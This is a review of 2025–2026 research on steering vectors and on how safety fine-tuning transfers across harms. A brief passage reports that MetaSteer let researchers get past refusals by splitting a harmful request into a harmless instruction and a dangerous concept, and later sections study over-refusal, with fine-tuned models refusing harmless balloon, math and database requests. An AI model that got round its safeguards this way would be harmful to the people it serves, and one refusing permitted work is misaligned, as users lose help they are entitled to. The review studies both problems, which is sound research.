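In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested vectors for simple relations between words, such as opposites. They extracted each vector from prompts in one of three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

The researchers compared two kinds of vector, both built from attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Function vectors use the heads that contribute most to the right answer. To find these heads, they gave the model scrambled examples such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?" and replaced one head's output at a time with its output from an intact prompt. They chose the heads that made the correct answer, "dirty", more likely. Concept vectors use heads whose outputs are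 similar whenever two prompts involve the same relation, whatever the format. The two methods picked mostly different heads, sharing at most 4 of their top 20 in any of the four models.

The test prompts contained a few pairs of English opposites, then a few English-to-French translations, then a new word. Without steering, the models tended to continue with French, and the vector was supposed to make them give opposites instead. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which next token's probability rose most, in percentage points, after adding a vector for opposites.

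| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open questions | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open questions | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore encoded both the idea of an opposite and a push toward French. The multiple-choice vector mostly made the model start its answer with a bracket. This is spurious transfer, because the vector imposed incidental features of its training prompts on a new setting. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model toward French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so they seem to have encoded something like "answer in a foreign language".

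Concept vectors were steadier than function vectors but usually weaker in the matching format. They had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they could strengthen an idea already in the prompt but not introduce one. Function vectors could start a task, although they too depend on what the model can already do. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which covers 12 tasks and six models, the success of function vectors correlated with the model's accuracy before steering at 0.72 to 0.87.

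Other work on languages is mostly encouraging. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) used vectors from one language to produce figures of speech in another. The vectors raised the average rate of the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. In many tests in English, Spanish and German, they did as well as vectors from the target language, but they did consistently worse in Bengali. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) compared probes and steering for grammar in 17 languages. Probes transferred less well between languages whose sentence structures differed more (correlation −0.66). Steering also worked across languages, but its strength did not follow this pattern, so how well a probe transfers may not be a good guide to how well steering will.

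A vector meant to represent a language should carry over to new tasks but not to other languages, and *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found roughly that. Vectors made from a test of whether one sentence follows from another raised accuracy on multilingual math problems from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly above the 76.5% from vectors made from the math problems themselves. Average accuracy fell from 65.9% with a language's own vector to 63.6% with its nearest relative's and 62.1% with the most distant language's, which was no better than a random direction.

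Steering vectors for writing style worked less well across tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) built 36 vectors from prompts written to elicit a particular style, then tested them on summarization and email writing, where the traits came through much less clearly. Combining vectors, up to four at once, weakened the traits further and made the text less coherent.

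## Can a model learn to make steering vectors for new concepts?

Difference-of-means vectors need labeled examples for every new behavior. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs numbers for another network to use, can avoid this need. A developer trains it once on thousands of written descriptions of concepts, with example answers for each, and it learns to turn a description into a steering intervention. Users can then describe a concept that was not in the training data, much as they could give GeDi any topic word.

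### How HyperSteer makes a vector

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, built hypernetworks for two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their best version takes a description s of what the answer should contain, such as legal terminology, and the user's prompt x, such as a request to explain how to sort a list. It works as follows:

1. The chat model processes x, and HyperSteer keeps the activations from layer 20.
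2. The hypernetwork, a trimmed copy of the chat model, processes s.
3. At each of its layers, cross-attention brings in information about the user's prompt. Each position in s supplies a query vector q, and each position j in x supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, computed from the layer-20 activations. The hypernetwork averages the values with weights proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of the vectors. The positions in x whose keys best match the query therefore count most.
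4. A small final network turns the activations at the last position of s into a steering vector, Δ(s, x).
5. The chat model adds this vector to its layer-20 activations at every position while it writes the answer.

For training, GPT-4o-mini wrote example answers y that include the described concept. The loss is the usual one for predicting text, but with the vector in place:

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, Δ(s, x))

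Training changes the hypernetwork's weights but not the chat model's. The hypernetwork learns to produce vectors that make the example answers more probable, so nobody has to supply a correct vector. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 descriptions, with 72 prompts for each, and kept another 500 descriptions for testing.

### The AxBench score

The descriptions and the scoring method come from a benchmark called AxBench. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), whether it relates to the user's instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

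score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an answer a score of 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give it a score of 0, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into unreadable text. A method's final score is the average over all its answers.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with five human raters about as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57), according to a test cited in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training answers, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it may prefer text like its own. That preference would favor a hypernetwork trained to reproduce such text.

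### HyperSteer on concepts it never saw

HyperSteer scored 0.934 on the 500 held-out concepts with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.091 for prompting. In the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini expands the concept's description into an instruction that goes before the user's request.

The best earlier steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.630 on the held-in set, which pairs 500 concepts from the training data with new user prompts. It can't be tested on new concepts because it trains a separate direction for each concept and needs examples to do so. The two sets seem about equally difficult, since prompting, which needed no training on either, scored 1.075 on the held-in set. HyperSteer therefore did better on concepts it had never seen than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it had trained on. HyperSteer scored 1.091 on the held-in set, so it kept about 86% of its performance on new concepts.

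HyperSteer scored much higher on held-out concepts when it had access to the user's prompt. A version that used only the description scored 0.633. Adding the user's prompt as text raised the score to 0.760, and cross-attention raised it to 0.934. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a fixed vector can help on some inputs and backfire on others.

Sun and colleagues also varied the number of training descriptions from 10 to about 16,000. Held-out performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of that number, N:

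score ≈ a + b log₁₀ N

Going from 100 descriptions to 1,000 thus adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Probes also did better when trained on more kinds of lies, and text generators when trained on more news topics, but here there are enough training concepts to show how slowly performance improves as more are added.

### Several small steps instead of one

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, argued that adding one vector is too simple an intervention. Their method, FLAS (flow-based activation steering), makes a small change to the activations, then uses the changed activations to compute the next one:

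hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) × v(hₖ, tₖ, c), where tₖ = kT/N

Here hₖ denotes the activations after k steps, c is the description, N is the number of steps and T sets the overall strength. The function v is a trained network about the size of one layer of the chat model, with cross-attention to the description. In the main experiments N was 3 and T was 2, so each step added two-thirds of v's output. If v depended only on c, the steps would add T × v(c) in total, the same as an ordinary steering vector v(c) with α = T. Because v also depends on the current activations, the direction can change from step to step and from word to word.

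FLAS trains on the same kind of data as HyperSteer but adds a penalty for making similar changes for different concepts. The table gives AxBench scores for both chat models.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

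With the 2B model, FLAS did almost as well on new concepts as on the ones it was trained on, and it beat prompting with both the 2B and 9B models. But Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from earlier papers instead of running the baseline. The original list of held-out concepts isn't public, so they set aside their own 500 and tested FLAS on 100 of them. They estimated that another draw of 100 could move the 2B score by about 0.04 in either direction. That variation is far too small to explain the 0.253 lead on the 2B model, but the 0.022 lead on the 9B model is effectively a tie.

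The extra steps account for less than half of FLAS's advantage over HyperSteer on the 2B model. With a single step, FLAS scored 0.837 on held-out concepts, compared with HyperSteer's 0.608. Two steps raised the score to 0.970, and ten did no better than three. Computing a separate change for each position in the text may explain some of the remaining advantage. FLAS's changes at different positions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, whereas HyperSteer adds the same vector at every position.

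FLAS also improved with more training concepts. Its held-out score on the 2B model rose with every increase from 9 concepts to 16,000, and passed the prompting baseline between 1,900 and 5,500. Most of the improvement came from the concept rating, and the score had not leveled off at 16,000.

A higher score doesn't always mean a more useful answer. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the user asks how to care for a wooden table, and the concept is "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". FLAS's answer lists oiling, cleaning and polishing as numbered steps, recommends a relative humidity of 30–50%, and scores 1.5. The prompted answer gives ordinary advice with a passing comparison to digits, and scores 0 because the judge found no trace of the concept. Many users would prefer the prompted answer. In another example, about why stars are hard to see from cities, FLAS's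 answer cites a US government agency for the claim that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky. It scores 1.2 because none of the three ratings covers accuracy.

### How new are the held-out concepts?

All of AxBench's descriptions are automatic labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder. This network breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, most of them inactive on any given text, and another language model writes a short label for each feature. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which uses ten AxBench concepts to test other methods, describes each concept as one of these labels.

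The concept labels overlap. Jin and colleagues' examples include "numerical references or identifiers" as well as the concept about numbers and their formatting. They chose the held-out concepts at random, so similar concepts could remain in the training data. A held-out concept in this test may therefore be little more than a rewording of one the model was trained on.

This leaves two explanations for the scaling results. With more descriptions, the network may learn a better general method for turning language into interventions, or the larger training set may be more likely to contain something close to each test concept. Removing whole groups of related labels from the training set, such as everything to do with numbers, would help distinguish between the two.

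One result does show transfer beyond Gemma, the model family whose features the labels describe. When Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on Qwen3-4B with the same labels, it scored 0.960 on held-out concepts.

The concepts are also mostly topics and styles. Sun and colleagues' held-out examples include Java interfaces, legal terms, time references, proper nouns and mathematical notation. A safety team would care more about dispositions such as honesty, which show up in what a model does across many subjects. A steered model could mention honesty in every sentence and still lie. AxBench's judge would probably still give it full marks for the concept, because the judge is instructed to check only whether the concept is present in the text.

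### Traits and emotions

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) ran the closest test of dispositions in *MetaSteer*. They trained small additions to a chat model's attention weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to AxBench descriptions. The additions stay fixed afterward, and the model processes the description along with the user's instruction. MetaSteer is therefore closer to fine-tuning a model to follow descriptions than to generating a vector for each one. Jafari and colleagues tested it on six models without retraining it for the new tasks.

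On the Big Five personality traits, MetaSteer scored between 4.84 and 4.96 out of 5. Prompting scored at least 4.84 on every model, which left almost no room to measure an improvement.

Two other tests measured choices as well as words. In the first, models steered toward an emotion such as anger or fear played games about dividing money. For each of 15 combinations of emotion and role, a model got two points if its behavior shifted in the same direction as people's does, and one if the shift was ambiguous. MetaSteer averaged 17.8 out of 30 across the six models, compared with 15.2 for the reference method. Random shifts up or down would average 15, so this is weak evidence that the emotions carried over into decisions. In the second test, models chose actions in branching social scenarios while steered toward prosocial, antisocial or self-interested behavior. The average rate of reaching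 the intended kind of ending rose by 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points on five models and did not change on the sixth.

In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much stronger control over evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behavior with another network that takes written descriptions. But their training data included the dataset that defines those traits, so the results don't show that the network can produce a disposition it wasn't trained on.

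### Side effects

Yang and colleagues used their evaluation suite, SteerScope, to compare 23 methods of adding a concept on 11 measures of side effects, including general knowledge, math, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on average. This held in at least 99.8% of random weightings of the 11 measures, though the figure fell to about 90% when the weights favored only a few measures. Side effects generally grew as steering became stronger.

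The next table shows changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-9B, first on English prompts and then on the same prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Concept, relevance and fluency ratings run from 0 to 2, and the last column shows the gain in the AxBench score.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.03 | 1.03 → 0.98 |
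| HyperSteer | 1.25 → 1.32 | 0.44 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.20 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
| FLAS | 1.15 → 1.01 | 0.41 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.31 | 0.85 → 0.60 |

HyperSteer added the concept more reliably in the other languages than in English, but its answers strayed much further from the user's request. FLAS had a similar problem, and on the smaller Gemma-2-2B its concept gain also fell, from 1.06 to 0.47.

Yang and colleagues trained and tested both hypernetworks on the same 500 concepts, so the prompts in other languages did not test new concepts. The comparison may also understate what the methods can do, because HyperSteer and FLAS had far fewer training concepts than in their original papers, and this HyperSteer's hypernetwork had only four layers, compared with 34 in the original 9B version. Still, their study is the only one of these to run FLAS and prompting side by side, and prompting scored higher on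 both models.

A method that works for any description can also work for harmful ones. Jafari and colleagues split harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a dangerous concept, then supplied the concept through MetaSteer. The models became less likely to refuse in some contexts.

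## Does training on some harms make a model refuse others?

Safety fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse one kind of harmful request might also lead it to refuse other kinds. Del Pinal and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by fine-tuning a small model on safety examples about a single kind of harm. They call improvement beyond the trained harm "emergent alignment".

### Twelve versions of one small model

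The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a pretrained model from 2023, and fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. This produced a helpful-only model, one that tries to do whatever the user asks. They then wrote four constitutions, each a list of ten principles for an AI to follow:

- consequentialist: the right action is the one with the best outcomes
- deontological: some acts are wrong whatever good they might do, and nobody may use a person merely as a means
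- virtuous: the assistant should be honest, just and wise, and should judge instructions before following them
- subordinate: humans set the goals and the assistant carries them out

The researchers made safety examples with a version of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model corrects answers according to written principles. The helpful-only model first answered a harmful prompt, such as a request for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation. A much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, then criticized and rewrote the answer over three rounds, following one of the four constitutions, and the final version became the training example. For the coworker prompt, all four constitutions led to a refusal, but for different reasons. The consequentialist refusal was based on the pain the coworker would feel and the trust the team would lose, while the deontological one was based on the coworker's dignity.

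For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues trained one model on safety examples about many harms, one on safety examples about harassment alone, and one on safety examples about illegal acts alone. Every training set had 500 safety examples and 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness. The researchers removed chemical and biological content from the harassment examples, so chemical and biological harm could be the held-out category for the harassment models. They also searched the illegal-acts examples for misinformation and found none, so misinformation could be the held-out category for the illegal-acts models.

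Each model answered 240 HarmBench requests five times each, and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each answer harmful or safe. The researchers left out HarmBench's copyright requests because even the broadly trained models did badly on them. The guard model LEG also did worst on copyright.

### Refusals of held-out harms

The helpful-only model gave harmful answers 92.1% of the time. The worst narrow model, trained on harassment under the subordinate constitution, gave them 35.8% of the time. The rate was between 18.5% and 22.8% for the other three harassment models, between 9.5% and 19.4% for the illegal-acts models, and between 4.4% and 15.8% for the broad models.

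These averages include the harms that the narrow models trained on. The next table covers only the held-out categories, where the helpful-only model gave harmful answers 97.6% of the time for chemical and biological harm and 90.7% for misinformation. The last column gives the share recovered, the measure from the first section. For the virtuous constitution and chemical and biological harm, for example, it is (97.6 − 44.3) / (97.6 − 8.6), or 60%.

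| Held-out category | Constitution | Harm rate, broad training (%) | Harm rate, narrow training (%) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Virtuous | 8.6 | 44.3 | 60% |
| | Subordinate | 10.5 | 44.3 | 61% |
| | Consequentialist | 13.8 | 31.9 | 78% |
| | Deontological | 7.6 | 36.7 | 68% |
| Misinformation | Virtuous | 4.1 | 13.3 | 89% |
| | Subordinate | 24.1 | 28.9 | 93% |
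| | Consequentialist | 5.2 | 24.4 | 78% |
| | Deontological | 3.0 | 15.2 | 86% |

Refusal clearly transferred to harms that were missing from the safety examples. But the harassment models still gave harmful answers to 32–44% of the chemical and biological requests. The subordinate constitution's share of 93% is the highest in the table, mainly because its broad model did so badly on misinformation. Its narrow model had the highest harm rate of the four in that test.

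For three of the four constitutions, the harassment models did worst on chemical and biological requests and second worst on cybercrime. This may be because a harassment prompt usually mentions the person it would hurt, while a request for malware may describe only the software. Illegal acts are probably more varied than harassment, which may have made them better training data. The illegal-acts models had low harm rates on chemical and biological requests too, between 4.8% and 14.3%, but the researchers hadn't removed such content from the illegal-acts examples, so this was not a held-out test.

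The helpful-only model had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how much a narrow dataset would add to a commercial chatbot that already refuses many harmful requests. It also included no harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests in general, although the 500 helpfulness examples should have limited this. The results cover only one small model and supervised training. They also depend on a single automated judge, which was told to count general information without usable detail as safe.

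### Why the constitutions changed places

With broad training, the virtuous model was the safest overall, the deontological and consequentialist models were statistically tied behind it, and the subordinate model was last. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was the safest at 18.5%, compared with 22.0% for the virtuous model. On misinformation, though, the consequentialist model was roughly level with the virtuous and deontological models after broad training but clearly worse than both after training on illegal acts.

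Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how well a constitution transfers separately from how well it works on familiar harms. Their idea that transfer depends on how firmly pretraining has established an outlook can't fully explain these results, because no constitution transferred best in both tests. The consequentialist constitution recovered 78% of the gain in each, the largest share for chemical and biological harm but the smallest for misinformation.

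The reasons given in the training answers may also matter. Consequentialist refusals are based on people getting hurt, a reason that applies easily to poisons and weapons but less easily to misinformation, which often has no obvious victim. Virtuous refusals are often based on honesty, and the virtuous model had the lowest harm rate on misinformation after either kind of narrow training. The experiment did not test this explanation.

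Some of the changes in ranking could also be due to chance, because the study trained only one model for each combination of constitution and training set. The significance tests treated the five answers to each request as independent, which makes a difference such as 18.5% versus 22.0% look more certain than it is.

### Refusing harassment and changing ethical opinions

All four constitutions might simply have made the model act like a generic good assistant. To check this, the researchers showed each model 360 statements about ethics, such as the utilitarian "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible," and asked whether it would say each one. The table shows how often the models agreed with two of the four outlooks tested.

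| Model | Agrees with deontology (%) | Agrees with utilitarianism (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 63 | 61 |
| Consequentialist, harassment examples | 32 | 84 |
| Consequentialist, illegal-acts examples | 56 | 75 |
| Deontological, harassment examples | 96 | 35 |
| Deontological, illegal-acts examples | 94 | 60 |

The harassment examples used the same prompts for both constitutions but moved the models' stated ethics in opposite directions. Bringing out a generic good-assistant persona in both models would not explain this difference. Del Pinal and colleagues see the difference as evidence that fine-tuning can bring out a specific persona, a character the model learned in pretraining.

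The other two constitutions gave less clear results. The helpful-only model already agreed with 93% of the virtue ethics statements, so virtuous training could not raise that figure much. The broad subordinate model hedged so often that it agreed less with every outlook, including deference to authority, where agreement dropped from 56.7% to 33.3%.

The test may also have been fairly easy, because the training answers contained ethical arguments. The deontological refusal about the coworker, for instance, cited categorical prohibitions against using other people merely as means. A model that learned to repeat such phrases would agree with many of the deontological statements. The test measured only which opinions a model endorses, so it doesn't show whether the models would act differently when the ethical theories disagree.

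### A shared direction for harm

Refusal may transfer because models represent different harms partly in the same way. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, split the activation direction for each category of harm into a part shared across categories and a remainder specific to that category. They used 11 categories: illegal activity, child abuse, hate (including harassment and violence), malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violation and tailored financial advice.

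For each category, they collected 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. One pair asked for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. The difference between the average activations for the harmful and harmless prompts gave a category vector v_c. Doing the same with pairs from all the categories gave a general harm vector, v_g. The remainder for category c is

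r_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g, where v̂_g = v_g / ‖v_g‖

The subtraction removes the part of v_c that points along the general direction. For example, if v̂_g is (1, 0) and v_c is (3, 1), it removes (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1).

Park and colleagues then added each remainder to the activations of three chat models while the models processed harmless instructions. They asked each model whether the instruction could cause harm and, in a separate test, checked whether the model refused it. The remainders for hate and adult content had the largest effects on harm judgments in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none.

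Within each model, the remainders that raised harm judgments most also tended to cause the most refusals (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94), but there were exceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate remainder raised the rate of harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the instructions, while the illegal-activity remainder raised harm judgments by only 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1%. Category rankings were also more consistent between models for harm judgments (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97) than for refusals (0.59 to 0.80). The refusal counts are somewhat rough because the researchers detected refusals by looking for fixed phrases such as "I cannot".

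This suggests how narrow training could transfer or fail to transfer. If training on harassment examples links refusal to the shared direction, the model should also refuse requests about weapons. If it links refusal mostly to the harassment remainder, the model could do equally well on harassment without refusing much else. Harassment may be especially prone to this because the hate remainder is a strong signal of harm even without the shared direction. The illegal-activity remainder is a much weaker signal, so a model learning to refuse illegal acts might have to rely more on the shared direction. This difference would fit the weaker transfer from harassment in Mistral, but the link is speculative because Park and colleagues studied finished chat models and did not train any on a single category.

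The remainders are still partly connected to general harm, since adding one at a given layer usually made the activations in later layers more similar to the general harm vector.

### Weights that several harms share

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a similar overlap in the weights that models use to write harmful answers. They estimated how much each weight W contributes to a harmful answer from

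change in loss if W is set to zero ≈ −W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on the harmful answer. A large increase in loss means that the weight helps produce the answer. They set the most important of these weights to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This changed at most about 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

To test transfer, they chose which weights to remove using one kind of harm and measured the effect on another, excluding prompts that involved both. When testing transfer from malware to privacy violations, for instance, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights chosen using malware alone also greatly reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with those for answering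 trivia questions.

The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, so producing harmful content seems to rely on partly different weights from recognizing it. Harmful answers were also more clearly separated from ordinary abilities in models with safety training than in models with only pretraining, so safety training seems to change more than refusals. However, the altered models refused more harmless questions about finance.

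These results make broad transfer more plausible, since different harms depend partly on the same weights. But Orgad and colleagues chose those weights directly, so the results don't show that training on safety examples about one harm will reliably change them.

### Rare harms and other languages

A large safety dataset usually covers many harms, but has relatively few examples of some of them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared the harms in its training data with those in three safety benchmarks. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. With the paper's method, which trains the model in stages, the rate of harmful responses about malware and cyberattacks fell from 24.2% to 3.8%, even though this category made up only 2.1% of the training prompts. Because the training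 data included some examples of this category, the result is weaker evidence of generalization than a test on a category left out of training. However, the test prompts did differ clearly from the training prompts in other ways, and a classifier could tell the two apart with an AUROC of at least 0.964.

*Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) describes a growing concern that models can refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in another language. This may be partly because most public safety datasets are only in English.

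One remedy is to make the model represent the same request similarly in every language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* adds a term to the training loss that rewards this similarity, so that safety training in one language can carry over to others without large amounts of safety data in each. For models that reason before they answer, translating the reasoning in the training examples, as well as the prompts, may also improve safety across languages. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* found signs of this in a small experiment, and suggests that a model trained to reason about safety only in English may not do so as well in another language.

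*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) and *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) both report that refusal training has often failed to cover requests in unfamiliar forms.

### Teaching the rules as well as the answers

Models often have the knowledge they need to refuse such requests. When Wang and colleagues sampled more answers to each request, they were increasingly likely to find a safe one among them. They concluded that ordinary refusal training relies on superficial shortcuts and does not consistently bring out what the model knows. Deliberative alignment tries to avoid this by teaching the model the safety rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models:

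1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it safety prompts together with the relevant rules, and have it reason about the rules before answering.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules on its own.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a second model that can see the rules scoring the answers.

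Constitutional AI, by contrast, uses the principles only to produce training answers, so the trained model has to infer the rule from examples. Many rules can fit the same examples, which is Goodman's problem. A model that has learned the text of a rule has fewer possibilities to choose from.

OpenAI reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", but its announcement gives no figures for this. It also reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless requests. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the method contributed.

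In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the tests only measured whether a model follows OpenAI's stated content policy. The tests also used attacks developed against models without this kind of training. Mowshowitz thinks the method helps models avoid mistakes within a written set of rules, but doubts that it would prevent problems such as deception unless the rules forbid them.

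Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a variant in which a reasoning model, the teacher, writes training examples for a smaller student model, using seven teachers and six students. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, and a larger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. A significant fraction of the harmful requests that first received an unsafe answer received mostly safe ones when the researchers sampled eight answers to each.

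The unsafe answers seemed to come from the student's original training. A student's activations were more similar to those of the same model before safety training when it gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers to each request and kept the one whose activations were least similar to the earlier model's. This reduced the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28.2% to 35.4% on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on a math test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

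## When does refusal spread to harmless requests?

Safety fine-tuning on one kind of harm can make a model refuse other harmful requests, but it can also make the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal, which is a form of spurious transfer. For example, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary instructions and refusals of harmful requests. The model refused to explain how to blow up a house, as intended, but it also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and advised caution when handling balloons.

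### The harmless parts of a harmful request

Most of the words in a harmful request are usually harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also mentions making a video and endorsing a product, and it begins with "Can you help me". Fine-tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to refuse requests that contain any of these parts, including the harmless ones, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

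To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request without the harm, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the new version. They then made three more versions that had less and less in common with it. One of the training requests asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal sensitive documents. Its harmless versions were:

- Trigger: how to get into the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely
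- Level 1: the same request in different words
- Level 2: the same request without "legally"
- Level 3: how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment", with no mention of a cabinet

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, using the loss

loss = α Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer)

where ℓ is the usual loss for predicting the words of the answer. With α = 1, the model trains only on refusals. With α = 0.2, each harmless example counts four times as much as each harmful one. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless versions, in percent.

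| Version | Before fine-tuning | Refusals only (α = 1) | Ordinary harmless data added (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Level 1 | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| Level 2 | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Level 3 | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

The results for α = 1 are weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse almost anything. The last column is more informative. Refusals fell by 26 percentage points as the requests moved away from the training data. The original model had refused hardly any of these requests, so the triggers weren't much more suspicious in themselves. But the trained model still refused 45% of the level 3 requests, which share little more than a general subject with the training requests.

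Llama 2 showed a similar drop with a different training method, from 66.94% to 31.73%. This is weaker evidence because Llama 2 already refused 22.18% of the triggers but only 3.21% of the level 3 requests before the extra training.

### Matched harmless data

The ordinary harmless data came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 matched examples, made by pairing the triggers with helpful answers. The next table shows the results, in percent, for the same Llama 3 model.

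| Test | Before fine-tuning | Alpaca | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| SQL-1k (database queries) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Koala (general user requests) | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
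| SORRY-Bench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 |

After training with Alpaca, the model refused nearly every math problem. Xue and colleagues suggest that technical words such as "inject" and "drop" sound dangerous in requests about security but are ordinary in database work. That could explain the SQL results, but probably not the math refusals.

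Another possible explanation is that Alpaca differs from the harmful requests in subject and style as well as in harm. The model can use any of these differences to tell the two sets apart, and may then group a math problem with the harmful requests. A probe can make a similar mistake when all the lies in its training data share one prompt format. Matched examples have the same subjects and much of the same wording as the harmful requests, so the model has to rely more on the harm itself. This would also explain why 248 examples about things like filing cabinets stopped the model from refusing math.

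The collapse on math was an extreme case. Qwen2.5 refused 30.4% of the math problems after the same training with Alpaca. Llama 3 refused none after reinforcement learning. Kim and Kim's Llama model, trained on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, still solved about 57% of GSM8K problems when the prompt included worked examples.

How closely the examples match seems to matter more than how much data there is. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with their level 2 versions, the refusal rate on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56%. With level 3 versions, the rate was 60.34%, slightly higher than with Alpaca.

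Matched examples also made the model answer more harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, it answered nearly six times as many as with Alpaca. This drawback was larger with reinforcement learning, where the share of harmful requests answered rose from 8.22% to 25.33% on SORRY-Bench and from 0.30% to 9.70% on HEx-PHI. But refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench fell from 67% to 18%.

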